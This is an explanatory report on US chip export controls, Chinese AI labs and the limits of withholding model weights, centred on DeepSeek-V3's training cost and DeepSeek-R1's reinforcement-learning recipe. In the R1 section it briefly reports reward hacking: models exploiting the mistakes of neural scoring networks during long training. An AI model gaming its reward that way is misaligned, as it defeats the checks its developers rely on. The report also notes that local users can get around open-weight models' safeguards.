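# Chinese AI labs under US export controls: what their progress shows about withholding model weights from a major power

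## The claim, the chip controls and the labs

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The leading American AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have kept the weights of their best models private during that time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and change it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have had to work without those weights and with a restricted supply of chips. Their best models now trail the best American ones by months.

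Estimates of the American lead have shrunk quickly. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) writes that some experts put the lead at three years or more in late 2022. DeepSeek's R1 model cut the estimate to months in early 2025, and new models from Moonshot and Alibaba briefly seemed to cut it to weeks in July 2026. Chow says one question this raised in Washington was how tightly to control access to the best American models.

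From that record one can build a case that keeping weights private buys little security against a country like China:

1. A major power can train capable models of its own, without anyone else's weights.
2. China has done so, in spite of the chip controls.
3. So withholding American weights delays a major power by months at most.
4. So the security benefit of withholding them from a major power is small.

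Steps 1 and 2 are empirical. Few people dispute them in outline, though which chips the Chinese labs used and how much they learned from American models are open to dispute. Step 3 is a counterfactual. It compares the actual world with an unobserved one in which OpenAI or Anthropic had published their best weights. The measured gap between Chinese and American models gives a first estimate of the difference between the two, since publication would have closed that gap immediately. The estimate could be too low, because a Chinese lab with American weights might also build its next model faster.

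Step 4 is a judgement about how much a few months matter. Someone could accept the earlier steps and still think three months matter a great deal, for instance if the model can break into computer networks and defenders need that time to repair them. The argument also applies only to major powers. A criminal group cannot train a frontier model, so it must wait until somebody publishes a model as good as the withheld one.

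### Weights, and what it takes to make and use them

In a January 2025 rule, the US government defined weights as numerical parameters that "help determine the model's outputs in response to inputs", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The largest models have more than a trillion weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot practically retrieve the copies.

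Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open-source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. None of sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the full information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires, so users have to guess at much of how these models were trained.

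*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows the practical difference between open and closed models. CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights from a public website and ran the model on its own cloud servers, without sending any requests to Z.ai. It had to query the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same comparison through cloud services. CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around the model's safeguards.

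Developers train a model's weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and after every batch developers shift all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts maths problems or programming tasks and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. Published weights contain the results of all training done before publication, so a lab that downloads them can skip the expensive pretraining and put its effort into its own post-training.

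Both training and running a model take chips in quantity. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Take an invented model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and has 20 trillion tokens of training text:

At 6 operations per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

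The six is the rule's multiplier, not part of the parameter count. An Nvidia H100, which the 2022 controls covered, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. One H100 would need about 950 years for the job, and ten thousand would need about five weeks.

Running the model takes less computation per token than training it, about two operations per parameter, but the computation continues for as long as the model is in use. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about half a second of one chip's time at the same speed, so a service giving a billion such answers a day needs close to 6,000 chips. Real services need more, because moving weights in and out of memory slows the chips down. Holding a trillion one-byte weights in memory takes at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. A country that received American weights would still need a great many chips to use them widely.

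### Lag

The lag at a given date is the time since the best publicly available American models first reached the level of the best Chinese model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives an example for open-weight models. On 4 November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, so the lag was 64 days. On 3 December, 29 days later, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

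A lag is hard to interpret without the date it was measured. It grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops, so the Chinese labs look closer to the American ones on a release day than they did just before it.

It is also only a backward-looking measure. On 3 December the highest American score was 368, set by Claude Fable 5.2. The time Chinese models will take to reach that score is the forward-looking lag, which can only be forecast. The two lags may differ if either side speeds up or slows down. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case Chinese models are further behind the best unreleased American model than any public comparison can show.

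### Chips, weights and outputs

The United States can withhold chips, model weights or access to its models' outputs, and it has treated the three differently. The government controls chips by deciding who gets a licence.

American companies mostly decide for themselves whether to release their models' weights. The January 2025 rule would have changed that by putting export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a presumption that the government would refuse any licence for China. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it deleted the category for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some American companies publish weights, most famously Meta with its Llama models, but the makers of the strongest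 American models have chosen not to.

Outputs are the hardest to withhold, since a company that sells access to a model is selling its outputs. The US government has tried to withhold them once on a large scale. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its Mythos and Fable models worldwide after the administration imposed export controls on them (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). Access returned on 1 July. A determined customer can usually get the outputs, and a lab can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation.

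The Chinese labs made their progress without access to the best American weights, while chips were scarce but obtainable and model outputs were fairly easy to get. Their progress is therefore evidence of what withholding weights achieves when labs can still get chips and outputs, and much weaker evidence of what it would achieve if they couldn't.

### The chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, requires a licence to ship any chip to China that exceeds its performance limits. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded to the first limits by designing products that fell just below them. Its A800 and H800 were versions of the restricted A100 and H100 with a slower link between chips, 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, the Congressional Research Service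 notes. A year after the first limits, BIS extended them to cover both chips, and Nvidia then introduced the H20, which was better suited to running models than to training them.

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, remained available for longer. Chinese firms could still buy huge volumes of it until December 2024, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

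Since 2025 the US has both tightened and loosened its chip controls. The government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It then approved the sales in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the stronger H200, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put that decision into effect. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) caps shipments of each product to China at half of what American customers receive. The November 2026 rule tightens the controls again, and BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop Chinese firms from getting around them by renting computing power in third countries.

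| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence requirement for top AI chips (A100, H100) and advanced chipmaking tools | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | Extension to chips designed to fall just below the 2022 limits (A800, H800) | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2024 | Extension to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Congressional Research Service |
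| April to August 2025 | Halt to H20 sales, then a reversal | Becher |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips, in place of a presumption of refusal | Federal Register |
| 19 November 2026 | Licence requirement for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies large-scale remote access | Morrison Foerster |

The US government approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional figures in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). But *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a Commerce official told Congress in July that very few H200s had arrived. The gap between approval and delivery matters for step 2 of the argument, because "in spite of the chip controls" covers very different situations.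 A lab that stocked up on H800s before October 2023 faced much milder limits than one that tried to buy chips in the spring of 2025.

### The four labs

Liang Wenfeng founded **DeepSeek** in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. It took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). It publishes the weights of its main models, and in April 2026 it launched V4, its first with more than a trillion parameters.

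**Alibaba.** Jack Ma and his partners founded Alibaba in 1999, and the company, now a listed e-commerce and cloud business, funds its Qwen models itself. It has published the weights of many Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max, its trillion-parameter model of September 2025, for its own service. A newer model followed in July 2026. (Alibaba also owns the South China Morning Post, which published the articles by Chow, Chang and Quaggin.)

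Yang Zhilin and colleagues founded **Moonshot AI** in Beijing in 2023, and its later investors include Alibaba. Its Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for model intelligence in July 2026, according to the Associated Press article *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026). Moonshot publishes the weights of its leading models, including its current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded **Z.ai** in Beijing in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at only $105 million. Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM models, and the latest on Lambert's October timeline is GLM-5.3, from August 2026. CAISI judged the previous version, GLM-5.2, about as capable as an OpenAI model six months older.

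Money is becoming less of a constraint, at least for DeepSeek. The Information reported in *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* that the company raised nearly $16 billion more in October 2026. State investors supplied 27% of that round, compared with 2% of the first, according to a summary by the Chinese outlet 智东西, *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). DeepSeek had doubled its fundraising target partway through, in part because the price of high-end Nvidia chips kept rising. The new shareholders include SMIC and ChangXin Memory, two of the companies China is counting on to make such chips and their memory at home.

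## DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million training figure

DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model on 26 December 2024, with a technical report that put the cost of training at $5.576 million. The programmer Simon Willison called the cost by far the most interesting detail in the report. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and the figure became world news because a Chinese start-up had apparently done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the drop baffling and disputed the comparison with American costs.

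DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure seems to be about right for what it measures, but the popular reading of it is wrong. If that reading were right, almost anybody with a few million dollars could train a model near the frontier, and withholding weights would hardly slow down a criminal group, let alone China.

### What the figure covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) counts the hours that Nvidia H800 chips spent on each stage of training and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

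| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining took 96% of the GPU hours. It used stretches of about 4,000 tokens, and context extension then trained the model to handle inputs of up to 128,000. Post-training appears to have cost almost nothing, partly because an internal version of R1 had already generated the examples for maths, code and logic, and the table does not count the work of building that model.

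DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, so the $5.6 million is an estimate based on an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, not an amount anyone paid. At $3 per GPU-hour, the same training would cost $8.4 million. The GPU-hour count is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the assumed price.

Liu and colleagues state that their costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and exclude earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The table also has no line for salaries. Much of the later dispute was about costs that DeepSeek had openly excluded.

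### Checking the hours

Simple arithmetic shows whether 2.664 million hours of pretraining is believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the total is:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The pretraining hours come to 9.6 × 10^9 seconds of chip time, so each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second. Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. The H800 computes as fast as the H100, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. V3's chips therefore ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak, or 17% of their 8-bit peak. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends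 in AI, got a higher figure in a similar check, 23% of the 8-bit peak, because it assumed a slower version of the H800. All of these rates are plausible. If DeepSeek had reported a fifth of the hours, the chips would have had to run well above their 16-bit peak.

A later DeepSeek paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports a measured training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which is almost exactly the reported number. The paper also gives each chip's speed as 3.85 × 10^14 operations a second, somewhat above the estimate here, because the rule of thumb leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. With the paper's fuller count of 250 billion operations per token, the two speeds agree.

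Both papers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that the company's account is consistent. Amodei takes the $6 million figure at face value but adds that outsiders can verify only part of it, because they can measure the published model's size but must trust DeepSeek's count of training tokens. Even if DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, training would have cost only about $11 million.

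Some people doubted the figure because V3 seemed too good for so little computation. Meta's Llama 3 70B took around twice as much computation to train and scores well below V3. Epoch AI attributes the difference to algorithmic progress, since the Llama model lacks many of V3's design improvements.

### Where the savings came from

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a better comparison because it was the strongest American open-weight model when V3 came out. Meta reports using 30.84 million H100 hours to train it, 11 times V3's total. Glenn Lockwood notes in *Llama 3.1* that Meta trained the model in 16-bit arithmetic and chose not to use a mixture of experts.

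| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPU-hours | 2.66 million (pretraining) | 30.84 million |
| Average operations per chip per second | 3.4 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^14 |

On this rough count, DeepSeek's chips worked no faster than Meta's. Nearly all of the saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, which needs fewer operations. DeepSeek's other engineering kept the chips busy even though this design is harder to run and the connections between the chips were slower. Although V3 was cheaper to train, its pretrained version beat the pretrained Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. On a set of competition maths problems, for example, V3 scored 61.6 and Llama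 49.0.

In an ordinary model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Most of V3's layers instead contain 256 small sub-networks called experts, plus one more that every token passes through. For each token, a scoring step picks the eight experts that suit it best and skips the rest. V3 can therefore store what it learns in 671 billion parameters while needing only as much computation as an ordinary model with 37 billion.

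The scoring step tends to favour a few experts, so some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven loads during training, which can make the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the software slightly lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, the change raised the score on school maths problems from 70.7 to 74.5, though a general-knowledge score fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

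Compressing attention memory saves money mostly after training. To produce each new token, a model has to refer back to all the earlier ones, so the software keeps intermediate results for each of them in the chip's memory. V3 stores these results in compressed form. Zhao and colleagues calculate that they take 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A 128,000-token conversation therefore fills 9 gigabytes instead of 66, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Compression also helps labs that train by reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts.

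The third saving was 8-bit arithmetic. Halving the bits in each number halves the memory it uses and can double a chip's speed. But eight bits can distinguish at most 256 values, so one unusually large number can cause those around it to be rounded to almost zero. DeepSeek's engineers rescaled the numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the signals passing through the network, so that an outlier affects only its own group. They also found that the H800 adds up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of up to nearly 2% in one test. They fixed this by moving the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 products. The operations most sensitive to rounding stayed in 16-bit or higher. On test models with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a fully 16-bit version's.

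DeepSeek still had to deal with the slow connections between chips that resulted from the export controls. The H800's cut-down link to the other chips in its server runs at less than half the H100's 900 gigabytes a second. V3's experts are spread across 64 chips in eight servers, and in every expert layer each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Without special measures, this traffic would have taken about as long as the computation.

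To reduce these delays, DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe, which sends batches of text through the model from both ends at once, so that the chips compute on one batch while another's data travels. The engineers also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, because the links between servers are even slower, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. Together, these measures let nearly all the data move while the chips were computing.

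The controls limited the size of the cluster. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulatory constraints limited the deployed network to just over 2,000. The same training run on the full network might have taken a week instead of two months, if each chip had worked as efficiently. DeepSeek could still train V3 on the smaller cluster, but a model needing ten times the computation would have occupied it for a year and a half.

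The originality of these methods is debatable. Amodei credits DeepSeek with genuine and impressive innovations, especially in attention memory and mixture of experts. Patel and colleagues point out that leading American labs had been training in 8-bit for some time. Nathan Lambert estimates in his Interconnects newsletter article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that only three to five other labs in the world had done many of these things well. DeepSeek published its methods, and Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy any improvement almost immediately.

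### SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion

Patel and colleagues compare quoting the $6 million figure to quoting one part of a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They estimate DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

The estimate assumes access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the rest would be H20s, which Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. The $1.6 billion works out to $32,000 per chip, an ordinary price for a chip and its share of the server. So the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of chips.

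The estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips is uncertain. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis introduce it with "we believe" and say they are confident only of a much lower figure, more than $500 million of spending on chips. Lambert cites another estimate, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, equivalent to about 20,000 of the older A100s. Amodei also gives the 50,000 figure, but he is repeating SemiAnalysis's count, so his essay does not confirm it.

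Even if the chip count is right, much of the money had little to do with V3. DeepSeek shares the chips with the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the two companies use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. The H20s are poorly suited to training, and some of DeepSeek's were still on order. The text gives no period for the $944 million, so it is hard to convert into a yearly cost.

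For all that, the broad point survives. The $500 million that Patel and colleagues are confident about is still ninety times the training figure.

### Amodei's comparison with American models

Amodei objected to the other half of the popular comparison, the "billions" that American companies had supposedly spent on each model. He writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months before he wrote, while DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. In his view, DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older for a good deal less money, but the cost ratio was nowhere near what people were quoting.

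DeepSeek's own tests fit this fairly well. V3 solved 42.0% of a set of real software problems, compared with 50.8% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 38.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, seven months before V3. On a competition maths exam, V3 scored 39.2%, compared with 16.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.3% for GPT-4o.

Amodei also argues that the low cost was no surprise. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. He also supposes that V3 was enough weaker than the American models to halve its expected training cost. Together, these estimates imply that a model like V3 would cost about an eighth as much to train as an American model from a year earlier.

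Amodei's conclusion depends on Sonnet's exact training cost, which he doesn't give. V3 was about five times cheaper if Sonnet cost $30 million, a little worse than his trend predicts, and nine times cheaper if Sonnet cost $50 million, slightly better than the trend. The fourfold rate and the factor of two are his own rough judgements, and he had an interest in the outcome because he competes with DeepSeek and supports the chip controls. But even rough figures are enough to rule out a breakthrough that made American spending pointless. V3 looks like a very good example of a decline in costs that was already under way and, as Amodei says, the difference was that a Chinese company achieved it first.

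### The cost of a run and the cost of a programme

DeepSeek's $5.576 million and SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion can both be right because they measure different costs. DeepSeek's figure is roughly what it would cost to repeat V3's final training run, for a lab that already had the code, data and settings and knew that they worked. SemiAnalysis's figure is an estimate of what it cost to equip a company that could develop all of that.

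The technical report describes some of the work in between. Before adopting a new method, DeepSeek trained pairs of smaller models with and without it. Liu and colleagues report three such comparisons on models of about 230 billion parameters, using between 540 billion and about 900 billion tokens per model. If those were six separate runs, they took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 15% of the computation for V3 itself. That total includes only the large tests that DeepSeek chose to publish.

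Lambert guesses in Interconnects that all the pretraining experiments used two to four times the reported computation, which would add $11 million to $21 million at $2 per GPU-hour. His own team trained about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe for Tülu 3, a post-training project, and a table like DeepSeek's would list only one of them. He thinks a year of DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million, given its 139 technical authors on the payroll and large stock of chips.

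Other labs show the same pattern. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, disclosed their research computing costs in January 2026 as part of going public. Epoch AI compared those costs with estimates of the cost of training the companies' released models. It found that final training runs made up a minority of the spending at both companies, and at a third it studied. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs, as would be expected if labs that are catching up need fewer experiments because others have already found out what works. Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

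A small group, such as a start-up or a criminal organisation, might be able to raise $6 million for the final training run, but it could not raise hundreds of millions, hire a hundred specialists and spend a year on experiments. It also could not count on getting the final run right the first time, and a second attempt would double the cost of that run. Lambert argues that the $5.5 million figure would be true at face value if DeepSeek had also released its training data and code. DeepSeek released neither in full, so anyone who wanted to repeat the run would first have to redo much of the research.

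But a small group did not have to repeat DeepSeek's work, because DeepSeek had published the weights. Zhao and colleagues note that a server costing about $10,000 can run the complete model at nearly 20 tokens a second, fast enough for one user. Publication cut the cost of having a model like V3 from hundreds of millions of dollars to the price of that server. Keeping weights private therefore makes a large difference to whether groups of this size can have such a model.

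The Chinese government could afford V3 and the work behind it, whether the total cost was $100 million or $2 billion. Having American weights would have saved it some months of work and a sum of money that is small for a government of its size.

Money could start to matter again if the programmes grow large enough. In January 2025 Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would probably be built in 2026 or 2027. He thought the chip controls could still work at that scale, because $100 billion of chip purchases is much harder to hide than $1 billion. On his account, V3 needed too few chips to be a fair test of the controls.

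## DeepSeek-R1: matching a reasoning model whose weights were withheld

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length in text before it answers. OpenAI withheld the weights, the training method and nearly all of the reasoning text. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's full o1 model in maths and competitive programming.

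Of the Chinese cases, DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to a clean test of whether a lab can replicate a model without access to its weights, though OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

### What OpenAI made public

Competitors could learn a good deal from OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), even though it did not explain how to reproduce the model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to write out its reasoning steps in a long chain of thought. Two charts showed that accuracy on AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, rose steadily as OpenAI used more computation for training and as the model used more on each answer. GPT-4o solved 9% of the 2024 problems, o1-preview solved 45%, and the full o1, which was not yet on sale, solved 74%.

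OpenAI showed o1's reasoning for a few sample problems and otherwise gave users only summaries. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience, and the wish to monitor reasoning that nobody had trained to look good. Outside researchers still had at least four hypotheses about how o1 worked, some of which involved searching through many partial solutions.

Simply knowing that a method works helps a follower, because failed experiments are hard to interpret. Suppose a lab gives an idea a 20% chance of being sound, and that even a sound idea fails on the first try half the time, through bugs or bad settings. After one failure the lab's estimate should fall to:

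(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

A lab that doesn't know whether an approach to building a reasoning model works might reasonably move its researchers to something else after a failed attempt. A lab that has seen o1's scores knows the approach is sound, so after the same failure it looks for the bug. OpenAI could hardly have sold o1 while keeping secret that the approach worked, since any customer can test the model on an exam.

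But DeepSeek had begun some of the work behind R1 before OpenAI announced o1. Its researchers had proposed R1's training algorithm in early 2024. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis article by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), reports that by the middle of that year every major lab was publishing research on using more computation per answer. DeepSeek's release list (2025) dates an early version, R1-Lite, to 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview. The 130 days are therefore the gap between two releases, and the work behind R1 may have taken longer. DeepSeek might have built a reasoning model like R1 without o1, though probably later.

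### R1-Zero: rewards for checkable answers

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models in *DeepSeek-R1*. They trained the first, R1-Zero, from the pretrained version of V3 by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions written by people. They gave it a short instruction to reason first and then answer, and it learned everything else by trial and error on maths, programming and logic questions.

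At each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over the run's 10,400 steps. A program checked maths answers against known solutions and ran code against test cases, then rewarded correct answers. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that kept the reasoning and the final answer in their marked places. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to score the reasoning because a model in long training tends to find and exploit the scorer's mistakes.

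Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) turns these rewards into changes in the weights. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i is its advantage, which measures how far that reward is above or below the group's mean, in standard deviations. If one of four answers is right and we ignore the format reward, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If three of the four were right, each right answer would have an advantage of only 0.58. If all four were right, or all wrong, the question would provide no training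 signal.

The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is:

J = average over the group of min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D

The ratio ρ_i is the probability the updated model gives to answer i, divided by the probability given by the model that wrote it. Clipping limits how much one batch can change the model. With ε at 0.2, the right answer's term would stop growing at 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, once the answer had become 1.2 times as likely. DeepSeek used a much looser limit in R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, setting ε to 10. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. β sets the weight of the penalty for drifting, and DeepSeek kept it small, at 0.001.

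The usual algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how well a partly written answer will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO at its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When DeepSeek had the model answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

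The method depends on a good starting model. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a question, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed 93% of the time. With a 1% chance, that falls to 15%, and most of the computation produces no useful signal. DeepSeek could follow OpenAI quickly because it already had V3.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also a poor general assistant. To fix these problems, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained V3 and alternated between training on examples and reinforcement learning. The table compares the intermediate versions, and its AlpacaEval 2.0 scores measure how well a judge rated their answers.

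| Version | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Thousands of examples of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable questions, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | About 800,000 examples, including the best of the model's own answers and general tasks such as writing | 78.1 | 62.1 |
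| R1 | Reinforcement learning on checkable and general questions | 79.8 | 87.6 |

The extra stages added only two points to R1-Zero's maths score. They mainly made it a model that people would want to use. In the last stage DeepSeek did use neural networks to score helpfulness, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit the networks when it trained with them for longer.

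### R1 beside o1

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1-preview | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 44.6 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1134 | 2029 | 1258 | 2061 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 | – | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 42.0 | 49.2 | – | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6 | 53.3 | – | 61.7 |
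| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 | – | 47.0 |

R1 matched a five-week-old version of o1 in maths and competitive programming. It was still slightly behind the September preview on graduate-level science, and far behind on obscure facts. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems trains a model to reason with the facts it has, but most of those facts come from pretraining.

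DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but took the December o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. Memorisation probably doesn't explain R1's maths results. On a Chinese olympiad held after V3's training data ended, R1 scored 78.8%, compared with 43.2% for V3 and 67.6% for the smaller o1-mini.

Cloutier and colleagues, who ran most of their benchmarks themselves, rated R1 lower, putting it 12.1 points below o1 on a combined scale where the best model of the period scores 100. Their tests included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard specialist questions, and R1 was weaker on that kind of material. An updated version, R1-0528, closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. The 2026 analysis *How far behind are open models* instead measures the time until R1 passed the scores that o1-preview had been first to reach on several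 benchmarks, which gives 4.3 months. So OpenAI's secrecy held DeepSeek back for four months or more than eight, depending on how much of o1's ability DeepSeek had to match.

### The $294,000 figure

In September 2025 Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its supplement gives a training cost of $294,000, again at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, creating the fine-tuning examples took 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000, for a total of 147,000. These figures are consistent with the described runs, in which 512 chips trained R1-Zero for 198 hours (101,376 GPU-hours) and R1 for 80 hours (40,960 GPU-hours).

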